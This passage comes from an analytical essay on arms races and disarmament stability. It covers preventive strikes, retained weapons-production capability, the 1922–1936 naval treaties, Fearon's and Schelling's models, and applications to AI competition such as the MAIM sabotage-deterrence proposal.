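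The example assumes that one strike settles the matter permanently. If each strike only buys time, A has to keep striking. Each strike takes 10 from A, so four leave it with 30, no better than if it had let B build. Repeated attacks may also convince B that restraint won't keep it safe. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of American military intervention, told Salem and Gharagozlou that opinion in Iran had shifted dramatically after two nuclear-armed states bombed the country twice in the middle of negotiations.

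An attack is even harder to justify if B has nuclear weapons. Attacking makes sense only if A would lose less than the 40 it would otherwise lose. If B is nuclear-armed, A could lose its cities, which are worth more than the whole dispute. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. A strike on a Russian warhead factory today would mean attacking a country with thousands of warheads. Even if two nuclear powers were both unable to race, neither could credibly threaten to bomb the other's new factories unless it feared the result of the build-up more than nuclear war.

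### Sabotage as a deterrent in AI

Some people do expect fear on that scale from advanced AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect a state that controlled superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at nearly everything, to be able to dominate the others. So they think rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter such a bid.

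Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) applies the logic of preventive war to data centres. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes it, argues that great powers are already heading into this situation and that governments should make it more stable. It recommends communication between rivals, better ways to sabotage and monitor each other's projects, and building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

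Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China trying to stop it:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone (70 percent likely).
- China then attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

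Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. The probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. Still, MAIM can fail at several points even if each step is more likely than not.

Critics point out that it is unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, whereas a company can add chips and automate its research a little at a time. Delaney collects counterarguments, including a reply to critics by Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja. One is that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which actions by its aircraft would lead a NATO country to shoot one down, and that uncertainty probably makes it more careful. An attacker could also start with small acts of sabotage, which would show where its limits were and leave time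 to negotiate.

Starting with small attacks also addresses the fear of nuclear escalation, since governments already tolerate a good deal of hacking. But small attacks may not delay a rival for long enough. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them and kept expanding. Missile strikes on data centres would do much more damage, but they would also be attacks on the territory of a nuclear power. MAIM requires something between the two, strong enough to delay a rival by months but mild enough not to start a war, and it is not obvious that such an option exists.

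The leading state might also protect its project by moving it underground or spreading it over many sites. One reply is that computing power is currently concentrated and easy to damage, and that the rival could catch up while the leader hardened it. This seems right for the next few years. A destroyed data centre is harder to replace than a damaged centrifuge hall in one respect, because so few factories make the chips. But the model weights and research would probably survive, much as Iran's uranium did.

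Speed is a greater difficulty, because the response window might shrink to weeks or less if AI systems start to improve their successors very quickly. AI Frontiers doubts that espionage and verification could keep up with such a breakthrough, and fears that each side would attack early because it expected the other to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that states need better ways to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. It expects AI to help with verification later, when development may need fewer or less concentrated computers. AI Frontiers objects that these tools don't yet exist and might arrive too late.

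Even if MAIM worked, keeping it stable would require some odd policies. Delaney notes that a government that favoured it might choose not to give its AI laboratories the strongest possible security, so that rivals could see what they were doing and sabotage them by hacking instead of with missiles. But weaker security would also let rivals steal the models and use them to race. If the government moved its laboratories into bunkers to secure them, it would look as if it were preparing a breakout and might provoke an attack.

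## Answering with a counter-build-up, and the case for keeping the capability

Between two nuclear powers, a threat to bomb a new weapons factory is hardly credible and sanctions are slow, so a counter-build-up may be the only response left. A state that has given up its racing capability would be slower to respond this way, because its own plants would take as long to build as its rival's and it would start later.

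In the invented example, new plants take 36 months to build, and the rival needs 14 months to get evidence and decide. If a state with idle plants can restart them in three months, the cheater's lead depends on which states kept their plants.

| Who kept idle plants | Cheater's first new warhead | Rival's first new warhead | Cheater's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 36 | Month 50 | 14 months |
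| Both | Month 3 | Month 17 | 14 months |
| Only the rival | Month 36 | Month 17 | None (19 months behind) |
| Only the cheater | Month 3 | Month 50 | 47 months |

Whatever the other side does, a state is 33 months better off if it keeps its plants. But if both keep them, the cheater's lead is 14 months, the same as if neither did, and it starts in month 3 instead of month 36. The evidence arrives in month 10, which leaves 26 months to negotiate, impose sanctions or look again if neither side kept its plants. If both did, the cheater has already been producing for seven months by then. Two states that value the extra time would do better to give up their plants together, but each is tempted to keep its own.

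The table assumes that outsiders detect a restart as quickly as they detect construction. They might be slower, because a restarted plant looks much the same from outside, or faster, because they would know where to look.

Giving up the capability does little harm if both sides would need equally long to build up and a 14-month lead would not decide the outcome. Two countries with thousands of warheads nearly meet the second condition. In *Nuclear "Hedging," Arms Control, and Today's Strategic Challenges*, Ford (2023), a former State Department official, expects that if the United States and Russia both loaded their reserve warheads, each would have far more deployed weapons but neither would gain a particular advantage. He adds that China's build-up complicates this.

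A counter-build-up does more harm where a small lead matters a great deal. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory. Giving up the capability is also risky if one side could rebuild sooner, perhaps because it has a larger civilian industry or hidden plutonium.

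### The case for keeping it

The forum post argues for keeping the capability because it would make cheating expensive. To profit, a rival would have to outbuild a competitor that was ready to respond, which would be especially hard if the competitor was richer. A state that modernizes its factories shows that it has the will and the ability to race, and it can decide separately what to deploy.

Suppose the cheater makes five warheads a month and has 70 by the time its rival's production begins. A rival wealthy enough to make ten a month draws level after 14 months and then pulls ahead. A rival that can make only six a month needs almost six years to draw level. The threat of a counter-build-up should therefore deter much better when the state making the threat can produce faster.

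The post's author later added that closed societies are probably better at racing secretly and suddenly shifting resources to weapons, while open societies are better at discovery and have larger economies. The author therefore argued that open societies should keep their technological lead and hold large-scale deployment in reserve as a punishment. The author also speculated in the post that Russia saw little risk in abandoning the INF Treaty because American warhead production was so weak. That is hard to test, and it was the United States that formally withdrew, after years of accusing Russia of violations.

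A second argument is that factories can replace stored warheads. Madelyn Creedon argued that better infrastructure would let the United States shrink the reserve it keeps as a hedge. She was speaking on the panel that probably prompted the post, recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Falling Apart?* (2019). Another panelist, the former Pentagon official John Harvey, recalled Defense Secretary Robert Gates warning that the country would have to return to nuclear testing unless it repaired the system.

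Someone replying to the post asked whether having fewer warheads but faster production would be safer, if production capacity can substitute for warheads. It probably would be in a sudden war or an accident, because only warheads that already exist can detonate. In a competition lasting years, it might make little difference.

Promised funding for the capability also helped get a treaty ratified. According to the Brookings Institution panel, the Obama administration promised billions more for the weapons complex while it sought the Senate's approval for New START in 2010. About a dozen Republican senators then voted for the treaty. Harvey thought they would not have supported it without the money.

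Ford extends the insurance argument to a world without nuclear weapons. *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security* recounts how Ford came to call the idea "countervailing reconstitution". States would abolish their weapons but deliberately keep the means to rebuild them, so a state that cheated would expect others to rearm soon after. This might also reassure governments afraid to dismantle their last warhead.

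In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Ford (2010) also examines the drawbacks of relying on the capacity to rebuild. Rivals might race to rebuild, an enemy might destroy the plants first, and a programme with nothing to produce might decay. In remarks published as Hudson Institute's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons*, Ford said he had become less optimistic that productive capacity could replace weapons entirely. In the 2010 paper, he still considers it useful for further reductions.

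### How quickly a "responsive infrastructure" could respond

American officials have promised a version of this policy since the Bush administration's nuclear review of 2001. They called it a *responsive infrastructure*, meaning laboratories and factories that could deal quickly with faulty warheads or new threats. In its 2010 review, the Obama administration expected restored factories to let the country reduce its reserve of warheads over time.

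Boyd (2014), in *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence*, doubts that this would be quick enough. One of the few sets of official targets allowed a year to fix a problem in the stockpile, 18 months to adapt an existing warhead, and three to four years to design and produce a new one. Boyd thinks even these were optimistic. The first replacement pit for the W88, an existing warhead, had taken 11 years to certify. During the Cold War, by contrast, the United States introduced a new type of warhead about every nine months.

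The most obvious use of such an infrastructure would be to answer a secret nuclear build-up. Boyd argues that the response would probably take too long unless the United States discovered the build-up very early. In the invented example, a design effort that began after 14 months and took three years would produce its first warhead in month 50, the same month as a state that had to build its plants from nothing. Making more of an existing design would be faster, so a state that wants to respond quickly needs working production lines for proven weapons, not just skilled designers.

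The responsive infrastructure has never fully existed. Scheber reports that the new posture was expected within a decade of the 2001 review, but in 2025 it was still perhaps ten years away. Creedon said that by 2014 the weapons agency was getting $2 billion less than the administration had promised for New START. A state that relies on retained capability has to keep paying for it, even in years when the state seems to face no threat.

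The United States has spent more than three decades without the ability to make new warheads in quantity. Russia still appears to have stayed at or near New START's warhead limits for most of the treaty's life. But the United States could have answered a Russian breakout within months by using its reserve, so this record doesn't show that the two sides would hold back if neither could respond quickly.

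### What the capability invites

The forum commenter's main worry about retained capability was that the rival would acquire it too. The first state may see its plant as insurance, but the rival sees that the plant could increase output on short notice. In the table, keeping its own plants protects the rival so much that it would be imprudent to give them up. Both sides then pay for idle plants and face the same 14-month risk as if neither had any.

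Actual expansion could have a similar effect. *Three Truths About the End of New START and What It Means*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Senator Ed Markey's warning that Russia would match any American loading of extra warheads and that China would use it as an excuse to build more. CSIS nevertheless favours expanding the American arsenal, and argues that if an arms race is under way, the United States is losing it. Matthew Kroenig had voiced the same worry on the Brookings Institution panel. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, James Acton and Ankit Panda also judge the United States poorly prepared for an arms race, but they cite this as a reason to question a strategy that would require one. Weak production capacity can therefore be an argument either for rebuilding the factories or for avoiding the competition.

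Keeping the plants also makes it easier to race secretly or very fast, as the commenter feared. It leaves less time for diplomacy too, because the production line would already be running while governments argued about it.

A false alarm can do lasting damage. Boyd asks how certain a government would have to be before it ordered an expensive and possibly destabilizing response. If it expanded production and the threat proved imaginary, leaders might be reluctant to scale back, or might cut too far. With a long build time on both sides, a government could at least start slowly and stop if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

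### A bargain that needs the threat to race

Some agreements may work only because one side keeps the ability to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states, one ahead of the other, trying to develop *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research brings smaller discoveries before then but can cause accidents that harm both states.

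The leader could pay the laggard not to compete, but the leader's advantage would keep growing until the laggard could no longer catch up, and then the leader could stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and resume racing shortly before that point. Expecting that, the leader would stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning repeats back to the start, so the two would never make the deal. Payments can survive for some parameter values in the model, especially when discoveries are slow, but they often fail.

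Sharing technology can solve this problem. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, and the laggard does no research. The gap stays the same, so the laggard's threat to resume racing does not weaken. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

The gap has to be the right size, though. In one high-stakes example, the leader and laggard both prefer the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing, because it no longer fears the laggard enough. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 and change nothing else, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader has too little to lose from a race.

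This supports keeping some capability. If the laggard closed its laboratories and dismissed its researchers, its threat to resume racing would weaken, much as it would if the gap had widened. But a return to racing is the only punishment in the model, so the model doesn't show whether sanctions or sabotage could replace that threat. The leader keeps working towards the breakthrough under the deal, so the deal reduces the number of racers but doesn't make both sides hold back.

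The deal can survive imperfect monitoring. In a version of the model where the laggard can do research in secret, it still sometimes prefers to comply, because research is costly and an accident would expose the work. Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Several countries that could have built nuclear weapons within a decade would not sign without getting something in return, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Historians disagree about whether this was really a trade. Some studies also find that civilian help makes states more likely to pursue a bomb, in which case the sharing that sustained the deal also shortened the time needed to build one.

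### The battleship holiday, 1922–1936

The naval treaties between the world wars provide a partial test of both views. In 1921 the United States was building 15 battleships and battlecruisers, and Britain and Japan also had large programmes. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 scrapped most of these ships and stopped nearly all construction of new ones for ten years. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the pause to the end of 1936.

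Japan accepted a battleship fleet 60 percent the size of the American or British one. Its navy was already taking about a third of the government's budget, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed that Japan could not win a building race against the United States. This is good evidence that the ability to race deters rivals, although the United States was using that ability at the time, not just keeping it in reserve.

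The holiday then reduced shipyard capacity. Beardmore's shipyard at Dalmuir in Scotland, which had built battleships, closed in 1930. A British industry scheme bought and closed yards with a combined capacity of more than a million tons a year, mostly because the Depression had cut orders for merchant ships. The Cramp yard in Philadelphia, which had also built battleships, closed in 1927, and the US Navy paid to reopen it in 1940.

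The shortages were worst in specialized parts. By the late 1930s one British company, Vickers-Armstrongs, made nearly all the country's heavy gun mountings, and in 1938 the navy had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia. Britain later designed the battleship *Vanguard* around four gun turrets that had been in storage since the 1920s, but the ship still didn't join the fleet until 1946, after the war.

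All three navies kept some skills by building cruisers and modernizing old battleships. Once the holiday ended, they started new battleships within a year of one another.

| Navy | First new battleship begun | In service | Months taken | New battleships by end of 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | January 1937 | December 1940 | 47 | 5 |
| United States | October 1937 | April 1941 | 41 | 8 |
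| Japan | November 1937 | December 1941 | 49 | 2 |

Before the First World War, Britain had built the battleship *Queen Elizabeth* in a little over two years. The later ships were larger and more complicated, so the holiday explains only part of the difference in build time. The United States could expand fastest once it decided to, largely because of its industry. In 1937 it made about nine times as much steel as Japan.

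Other governments had time to respond to Japan's build-up, but they knew too little about its new battleships to match them. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which required two years' notice, and its first new battleship, the *Yamato*, entered service seven years after the announcement. Japan kept the ship's size secret. In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked whether Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons, the limit they had agreed among themselves, and Japan refused to answer. By June they had treated the refusal as sufficient evidence and raised their limit to 45,000 tons. The *Yamato* actually displaced about 64,000 tons, and American intelligence underestimated its guns for most of the war.

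Japan also shortened its build times while the treaties were still in force. It designed several naval support ships for quick conversion into aircraft carriers, and the 6-inch guns on its *Mogami*-class cruisers could be replaced with larger ones. The ships looked compliant, as a civilian enrichment plant might, but they left less work to do before a breakout.

No navy gained a decisive lead in battleships by starting secretly, which is encouraging for the forum claim. But the three powers had given up new ships and not the steelworks, so none was unable to race. The case for keeping the capability is also mixed. American industry did not deter Japan from leaving the treaties, although Japanese admirals knew how large it was. The United States was slow to use that industry because it took so long to decide to expand its fleet. It authorized a 20 percent larger fleet in May 1938 and a further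 70 percent expansion only in July 1940, after Germany had defeated France.

The 1940 programme eventually worked as a counter-build-up. Japan began the Pacific war with about ten carriers against three in the American Pacific Fleet. By the end of 1943 American yards had delivered seven large new carriers and nine smaller ones. But Japan's naval staff had expected the balance to shift, estimating that the Japanese fleet would fall from about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944. The American oil embargo was the more immediate cause of the war, but the coming American ships gave Japan a strong reason to attack before they arrived.

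## The objection that disarmed rivals would rush to rearm

Two states that give up their plants together gain time to deal with a suspected build-up, but they have to stay calm enough to use it. Critics of nuclear disarmament doubt that they would. They argue that if neither side had any weapons, the first few might be enough to win a war, so each would want to start building as soon as it suspected the other of doing so. This argument concerns a world without nuclear weapons, but the forum claim also covers a milder case, in which both rivals keep their arsenals and give up only the means to enlarge them quickly.

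### Why zero is unstable in a simple model

Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, works out how many weapons two equal rivals need before neither has a reason to attack. In each period of the model, both decide simultaneously whether to build one unit of arms. They then see what the other has done and decide whether to attack. Units never wear out. An attacker with at least *m* times the defender's arms is certain to win and takes over the loser, and an attacker with fewer loses everything. A high *m* means defence is easy.

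Suppose both have *a* units. If one of them builds and the other doesn't, it has *a* + 1 units against *a*. That isn't enough to win if

a + 1 < ma, which is the same as a > 1/(m − 1).

The first stable level is the smallest whole number above 1/(m − 1).

| Advantage needed to win (*m*) | 1/(*m* − 1) | First stable level | Ratio after one unanswered unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 unit each | 2 to 1 |
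| 2 to 1 | 1 | 2 units each | 3 to 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 2 | 3 units each | 4 to 3 |

One unit each would not be stable in the middle row, because a second unit would give the builder exactly the two-to-one advantage it needs. As *m* falls towards 1, the stable level rises without limit, and when *m* equals 1 the rivals never stop building.

Zero arms is not stable in Fearon's model for any value of *m*. Even if conquest required a hundred-to-one superiority, a state could conquer an unarmed neighbour with a single unit, because one unit against none exceeds any ratio. Both states therefore build from the first period and stop when they reach the stable level. An agreement can't hold them below that level. The threat of retaliation supports restraint in the usual repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in this model a state that has been cheated has already lost the war and can't retaliate.

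Small imbalances are also more dangerous at low levels. When *m* is 1.5 and one side leads by one unit to none, or by two to one, war or coercion is highly likely. At three units to two, the side that is behind will very probably catch up, and the rivals settle at three each. Schelling likewise concluded from his arithmetic about missiles that larger forces can tolerate larger errors.

### What the result depends on

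The states in this model want territory. Suppose a state's income is *v* per period, a unit of arms costs *c*, and income in the next period counts for δ times as much as income now. Conquest adds a fraction β to the winner's income from then on. Building one unit to attack an unarmed rival pays if

δβv > c(1 − δ).

In one illustration, Fearon sets the cost of a unit of arms at half a period's income and δ at 0.9. With those values, attacking is worthwhile whenever conquest would add more than about 6 percent to the winner's income. Below that threshold, zero arms is stable and neither state builds. Two governments with no wish to conquer could therefore stay disarmed if each knew this about the other. States in the model have that knowledge, but real governments seldom can.

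The states also begin with no armed forces, and Fearon concedes that it is hard to think of a real case. Two countries that had abolished nuclear weapons would still have armies and air forces. If each side's other forces are worth *k* units of the abolished weapon, a side that builds one unit changes the ratio from *k* against *k* to *k* + 1 against *k*, and disarmament is stable if *k* is above 1/(m − 1). With *m* at 1.5, other forces worth three units would be enough. Stability therefore depends heavily on how much the first new weapon adds to the forces both sides already have. One extra battleship adds little to a large navy, but strategists disagree about how much one nuclear weapon would add.

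The last important assumption is that a state can finish a unit before its rival reacts. Fearon treats the length of a period as the time it takes to observe a build-up and respond to it, so one unit is whatever a state can build in that time. Agreements can't lower the stable level directly in this model, but Fearon suggests they might do so indirectly, by improving monitoring and shortening this period.

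A second version of the model shows a different danger. Here the side with more arms is only more likely to win, and rivals that start with nothing may prefer to fight almost immediately, at even odds, because they don't want to pay for the whole build-up. If *a** is the first stable level, they fight when

c(1 − δ^(a*−1)) > v(1 − β)/2.

The left side is the cost of continuing the build-up, and the right side is what a state loses on average by gambling on an even war. With an income of 1, a β of 0.8, the same values as before for *c* and δ, and a stable level of three units, the left side is 0.095 and the right side is 0.1, so the rivals build up and stay at peace. If each extra unit makes more difference in battle, the stable level rises to six. The left side is then 0.205, so they fight. Rivals that needed new factories before they could build any weapons would have to spend more on the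 build-up, which in this respect could make war more tempting.

### When the missing thing is a factory

In the invented example, a state needs 36 months to build its plants. Its rival has gathered evidence and made a decision after 14 months, when the builder has a construction site but no weapons. If the rival can stop the work in the remaining 22 months, the builder never gets to hold one unit of arms while its rival has none. In that case, the long build time removes the advantage that makes zero arms unstable in Fearon's model.

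If the rival can only build plants of its own, the problem returns in month 36. The builder has its first warhead then and 70 by month 50, when the rival finishes its first. If both keep making five a month, the builder's advantage falls below three to one after month 57, below two to one after month 64 and below 1.5 to one after month 78. The rival's 14-month delay would therefore give a builder that needed only a 1.5-to-one advantage 42 months in which it could win a war.

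The same head start would mean much less if both sides had kept their weapons. When a state can add *g* weapons before its rival adds any, the condition for stability becomes

a > g/(m − 1).

When one side can add 70 warheads by surprise, the lowest stable level is 36 each if an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, 71 if it needs two to one, and 141 if it needs 1.5 to one. Two rivals with 1,550 deployed warheads each, the old New START limit, would be far above all of these levels, and another 70 would give the builder an advantage of less than 5 percent.

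Counting warheads is a crude way to measure nuclear strength, since even a much smaller arsenal can deter if it survives an attack. This strengthens the conclusion that the fear of a rush to rearm is a serious objection to giving up both the weapons and the plants, but a weak objection to giving up only the plants.

### Schelling's nervous world

Fearon's model contains no advantage in striking first, but Schelling's case against complete disarmament is mostly about that advantage. He first made the case in a 1962 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", and returned to it in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A 2026 post on the blog Isegoria, "The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it", reproduces long passages from the book.

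Schelling argued in 1966 that if neither side had nuclear weapons, a difference in how fast the two could rearm might decide the outcome, whether rearming took days or months. The side that expected to get a few dozen megatons first would expect to dominate the other. This agrees with the second timing condition, in which a long build time does not reduce the builder's head start.

The slower side could attack its rival's nuclear plants with ordinary explosives, commandos or saboteurs, though this would be dangerous. Schelling compared the plants to the king in chess, because each side would fight mainly to protect its own and destroy the other's. The side that rearmed first could win without overcoming the enemy's defences.

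In his 2009 essay, Schelling describes how such a race might begin. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator, so inspectors could never be sure they had found it all. He thinks a responsible government would keep some available for a crisis and would have to assume that others had done the same. When a major war looked possible, each would expect the others to start rebuilding and would begin its own effort, secretly or openly.

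The first government to finish a few weapons could use them on its enemy's rebuilding sites while it continued to build. It could threaten to use them unless the enemy let inspectors or saboteurs in to dismantle its programme. Or it could try to kill the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. A government that expected the same treatment if it came second might see any of these as self-defence.

Schelling imagines a dozen or more disarmed countries with plans to rebuild their weapons at a moment's notice, lists of foreign plants to attack, practice drills and secure emergency communications. Their intelligence agencies' top priority would be to find rival sites and learn how ready they were. He concludes that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt."

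The obvious precedent is the mobilization of European armies in 1914. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that the steps a country took to prepare for war were the same ones it would take to start one, and that they looked that way to its enemies. Russia could not mobilize against Austria alone without leaving itself exposed to Germany, but mobilizing fully threatened Germany. A government that reopened a weapons plant as a precaution would have the same difficulty showing that this was its only motive.

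Schelling worries most about war, since the United States built its first nuclear weapons during one. He asks whether a government would accept defeat without trying to build them again. Very tentatively, he suggests a possible way out of a crisis in which the rivals might agree to rearm together, each building a small arsenal under the inspection system they had used to verify disarmament. In Fearon's terms, both would move from zero to the first stable level at the same time. Schelling hopes that others have better answers, and points readers to essays by Scott Sagan and Sverre Lodgaard in the same journal issue.

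### Deterrence by the ability to rebuild

Other writers thought the same ability to rebuild could keep the peace. Ford traces the idea to 1946, when an American committee proposed that an international authority should own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The authority could not defend a plant against the country where it stood, so the committee wanted to spread the plants among the major powers. A government would then know that if it seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs, and it would gain little.

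The writer Jonathan Schell revived this approach in *The Abolition* (1984), where he looked for a way to abolish nuclear weapons without a world government to enforce the ban. Since nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make them, he proposed to use it. Countries would abolish the weapons but stay ready to produce new ones, so that "factory would deter factory". He called this weaponless deterrence. According to Gill's *Better late than never*, Schell first made the concept widely known, and writers in the 1990s developed it under the name of virtual nuclear arsenals.

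Some later versions were less drastic. In 1993, researchers at RAND suggested that the major powers might keep a few weapons, along with the ability to rebuild many hundreds within months. The analyst Michael Mazarr edited a 1997 book about virtual arsenals. States with such arsenals would store warheads, missiles and guidance systems separately and could reassemble a few dozen weapons in days or weeks.

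These proposals depend on a short build time, while the forum claim depends on a long one. With a short build time, both sides could respond quickly to cheating, but neither would have much time to check whether an alarm was real. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, Perkovich and Acton (2009) distinguish virtual arsenals, which a state could turn into weapons within weeks, from "surge capabilities", which would take months. They think virtual arsenals might discourage a former nuclear power's allies from seeking their own weapons, but are unsure whether surge capabilities would.

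They also expect that any country giving up its last weapons would want one or the other. An opposition party could easily attack a government for keeping no means of rebuilding, and once one nuclear power insisted on keeping the means to rebuild, the rest would either follow or refuse to disarm. Governments seem more likely to agree to Schell's arrangement than to the forum commenter's, even if the commenter's would be calmer.

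Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, points out that virtual deterrence appeals to the same belief in self-help that people usually cite against disarmament. Acton asks when such a system would be stable, and when states would have little incentive to rearm merely because they feared an adversary might. The second part is harder to answer, because two governments that both wanted to comply could still frighten each other into a race.

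How strongly a state must suspect its rival before it rearms depends on what happens to the side that comes second. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to a state and a race is worth 1.0, as in Gan's model of an AI pause. If the state starts building, it gets a race. If it waits and its rival has already started, it falls behind. Gan values waiting while the rival advances at 0.6, and at that value the state should wait unless it thinks there is more than a 79 percent chance that its rival has started. If falling behind means conquest, which we might value at −5, the state should start building at any chance above 20 percent. In a serious crisis, a government could easily believe there was a 20 percent chance that its rival had started when it had not.

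### Ford's doubts about a crisis

A state can safely fall behind in rearming if its plants would survive an attack and let it catch up. Ford doubts that they would. An enemy can stop a missile on a submarine at sea only by destroying the missile or the submarine, and both are hard to find. But it might be able to stop a country from rebuilding its arsenal by attacking just the plutonium store, the assembly plant, the missiles, or the transport and communications between them. If a rebuilding programme had five essential parts and each had an 80 percent chance of surviving, all five would survive only about a third of the time.

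The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz thought deep tunnels could largely solve this problem. Ford replies that protecting the parts in separate caves would not be enough, because a country would need them to function together as a system. Schell had suggested dispersing production in an emergency, but he also wanted inspectors to watch the plants in normal times. As Perkovich and Acton observe, inspection would reveal where the plants were, and an enemy could destroy them before anyone moved the equipment.

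Rivals with no plants at all would be in a somewhat better position. An enemy would have few fixed targets at the start of a crisis, so attacking early would achieve less. The targets would appear only when construction began, and the enemy would then face the choices Israel faced over the Syrian reactor. Hidden plutonium and experienced scientists would still be worth attacking, if the enemy could find them.

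Defenders of virtual arsenals have argued that a race to rebuild need not end in an attack. Mazarr thought states were very unlikely to adopt plans for launching weapons as soon as they had assembled them. Ford is not fully reassured, because a country that had won the race and could still destroy its rival's plants would have a strong reason to do so, whatever its official plans. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command systems, argued that the first rebuilt weapons would steady the rest of the race. Ford answers that if ready weapons are steadying, it seems unwise to dismantle them. His answer is close to Fearon's result that the stable level of arms is low but above zero.

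In 1960, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn worried that a state with a clear lead in the race to rearm might attack, believing that it was doing the world a service by ending the race before another balance of terror formed. He also thought that the balance might be more stable if arsenals were not extremely small, because a secret stockpile would then matter less. Ten hidden warheads could be decisive against a country with no weapons but would hardly matter to one with several hundred.

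A long build time worsens one of the dangers Ford discusses. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz worried that a state could quickly seize territory before its victim had rebuilt any weapons. Once rearmed, the victim would have to threaten nuclear war to recover a city it had already lost. With a 36-month build time, the aggressor would have three years to settle in. The victim would need conventional forces strong enough to prevent the seizure, or allies that could help reverse it.

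The ability to rebuild would not deter every state, either. A country that feared its neighbour's army might prefer a world in which both had nuclear weapons to one in which neither did. In the deterrence formula (T − C) / (T − R), the payoff from getting caught, R, would then be higher than the payoff from restraint, C. The required chance of a response would be above 100 percent, so even a certain counter-build-up would not deter the country. Its rivals would have to threaten sanctions or a strike, or make it feel safer without nuclear weapons. Ford noted in 2010 that writers on the subject had given this problem little attention.

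Missile defences might help. Schell and the defence analyst Keith Payne both thought defences could protect a country against the small, untested force that a cheater could build in secret, at least long enough for others to rebuild. But a cheater with good defences might have little to fear from the small arsenals that others built in reply. Defences are therefore most useful when complying states have them and the cheater doesn't, which would be hard to arrange in a treaty that treated everyone equally.

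Some supporters of abolition are encouraged by the international ban on biological weapons, which exists even though many countries could make these weapons from ordinary civilian technology. Ford objects that the ban has no system for verification or enforcement, and that nuclear powers would be unlikely to accept disarmament without one. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued while the ban was in force, considerably strengthens this objection.

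### Whether the first few bombs would decide anything

Bollfrass (2009), then at the Stimson Center in Washington, replies in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that Schelling exaggerates what a handful of nuclear weapons can do. Drawing on work by the writer Ward Wilson, Bollfrass argues that they are good at destroying cities, but that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, General Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, the Southern capital, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded and faced certain defeat.

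If this is right, the first new weapon adds fairly little to the forces that a disarmed country would still have, and zero weapons can be stable even in Fearon's model. But an attacker could target the enemy's rebuilding sites instead of its cities, which is the strategy Schelling fears most. A country rebuilding in a hurry would have only a few such sites. The United States has planned just two places for making new plutonium pits. Five or ten bombs might not defeat an army, but they could keep the enemy from building any until the attacker had a hundred.

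Japan's surrender in 1945 is the only direct evidence of whether a few bombs can be decisive, and historians still disagree about how much it was due to the two atomic bombs and how much to the Soviet Union's entry into the war that same week. In a crisis, governments would act on what they believed, so leaders who thought the first few bombs would be decisive might rush to build them even if Wilson's history was correct.

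Bollfrass replies that the major powers would never have disarmed unless they had already accepted that nuclear weapons were of limited use. They would also have set up a stronger system of enforcement, with a swift conventional response to any violation, and Russia and the United States would have settled their main quarrels. Bollfrass therefore expects governments to weigh the costs before rebuilding, and doubts that the temptation to strike first would be irresistible.

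This reply is persuasive about the day the last weapon was dismantled, but less so about 20 years later, when new leaders might not share their predecessors' views of nuclear weapons and relations could have worsened again. Schelling is asking what would happen after such a change, since it would hardly matter whether either side could race if good relations were guaranteed.

The temptation to strike first may also be weaker than Schelling's essay suggests. Schelling himself remarked in *Arms and Influence* that a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if it makes the passengers more careful. Similarly, governments that knew any crisis could start a nuclear race might take more care to avoid crises. But relying on this would be risky, and most strategists would prefer an arrangement that depends less on governments being careful. According to Perkovich and Acton, the British defence official Michael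 Quinlan concluded that a world in which a few states kept modest arsenals in the background would be more stable over the long term than one with only virtual arsenals.

### Short crises and long wars

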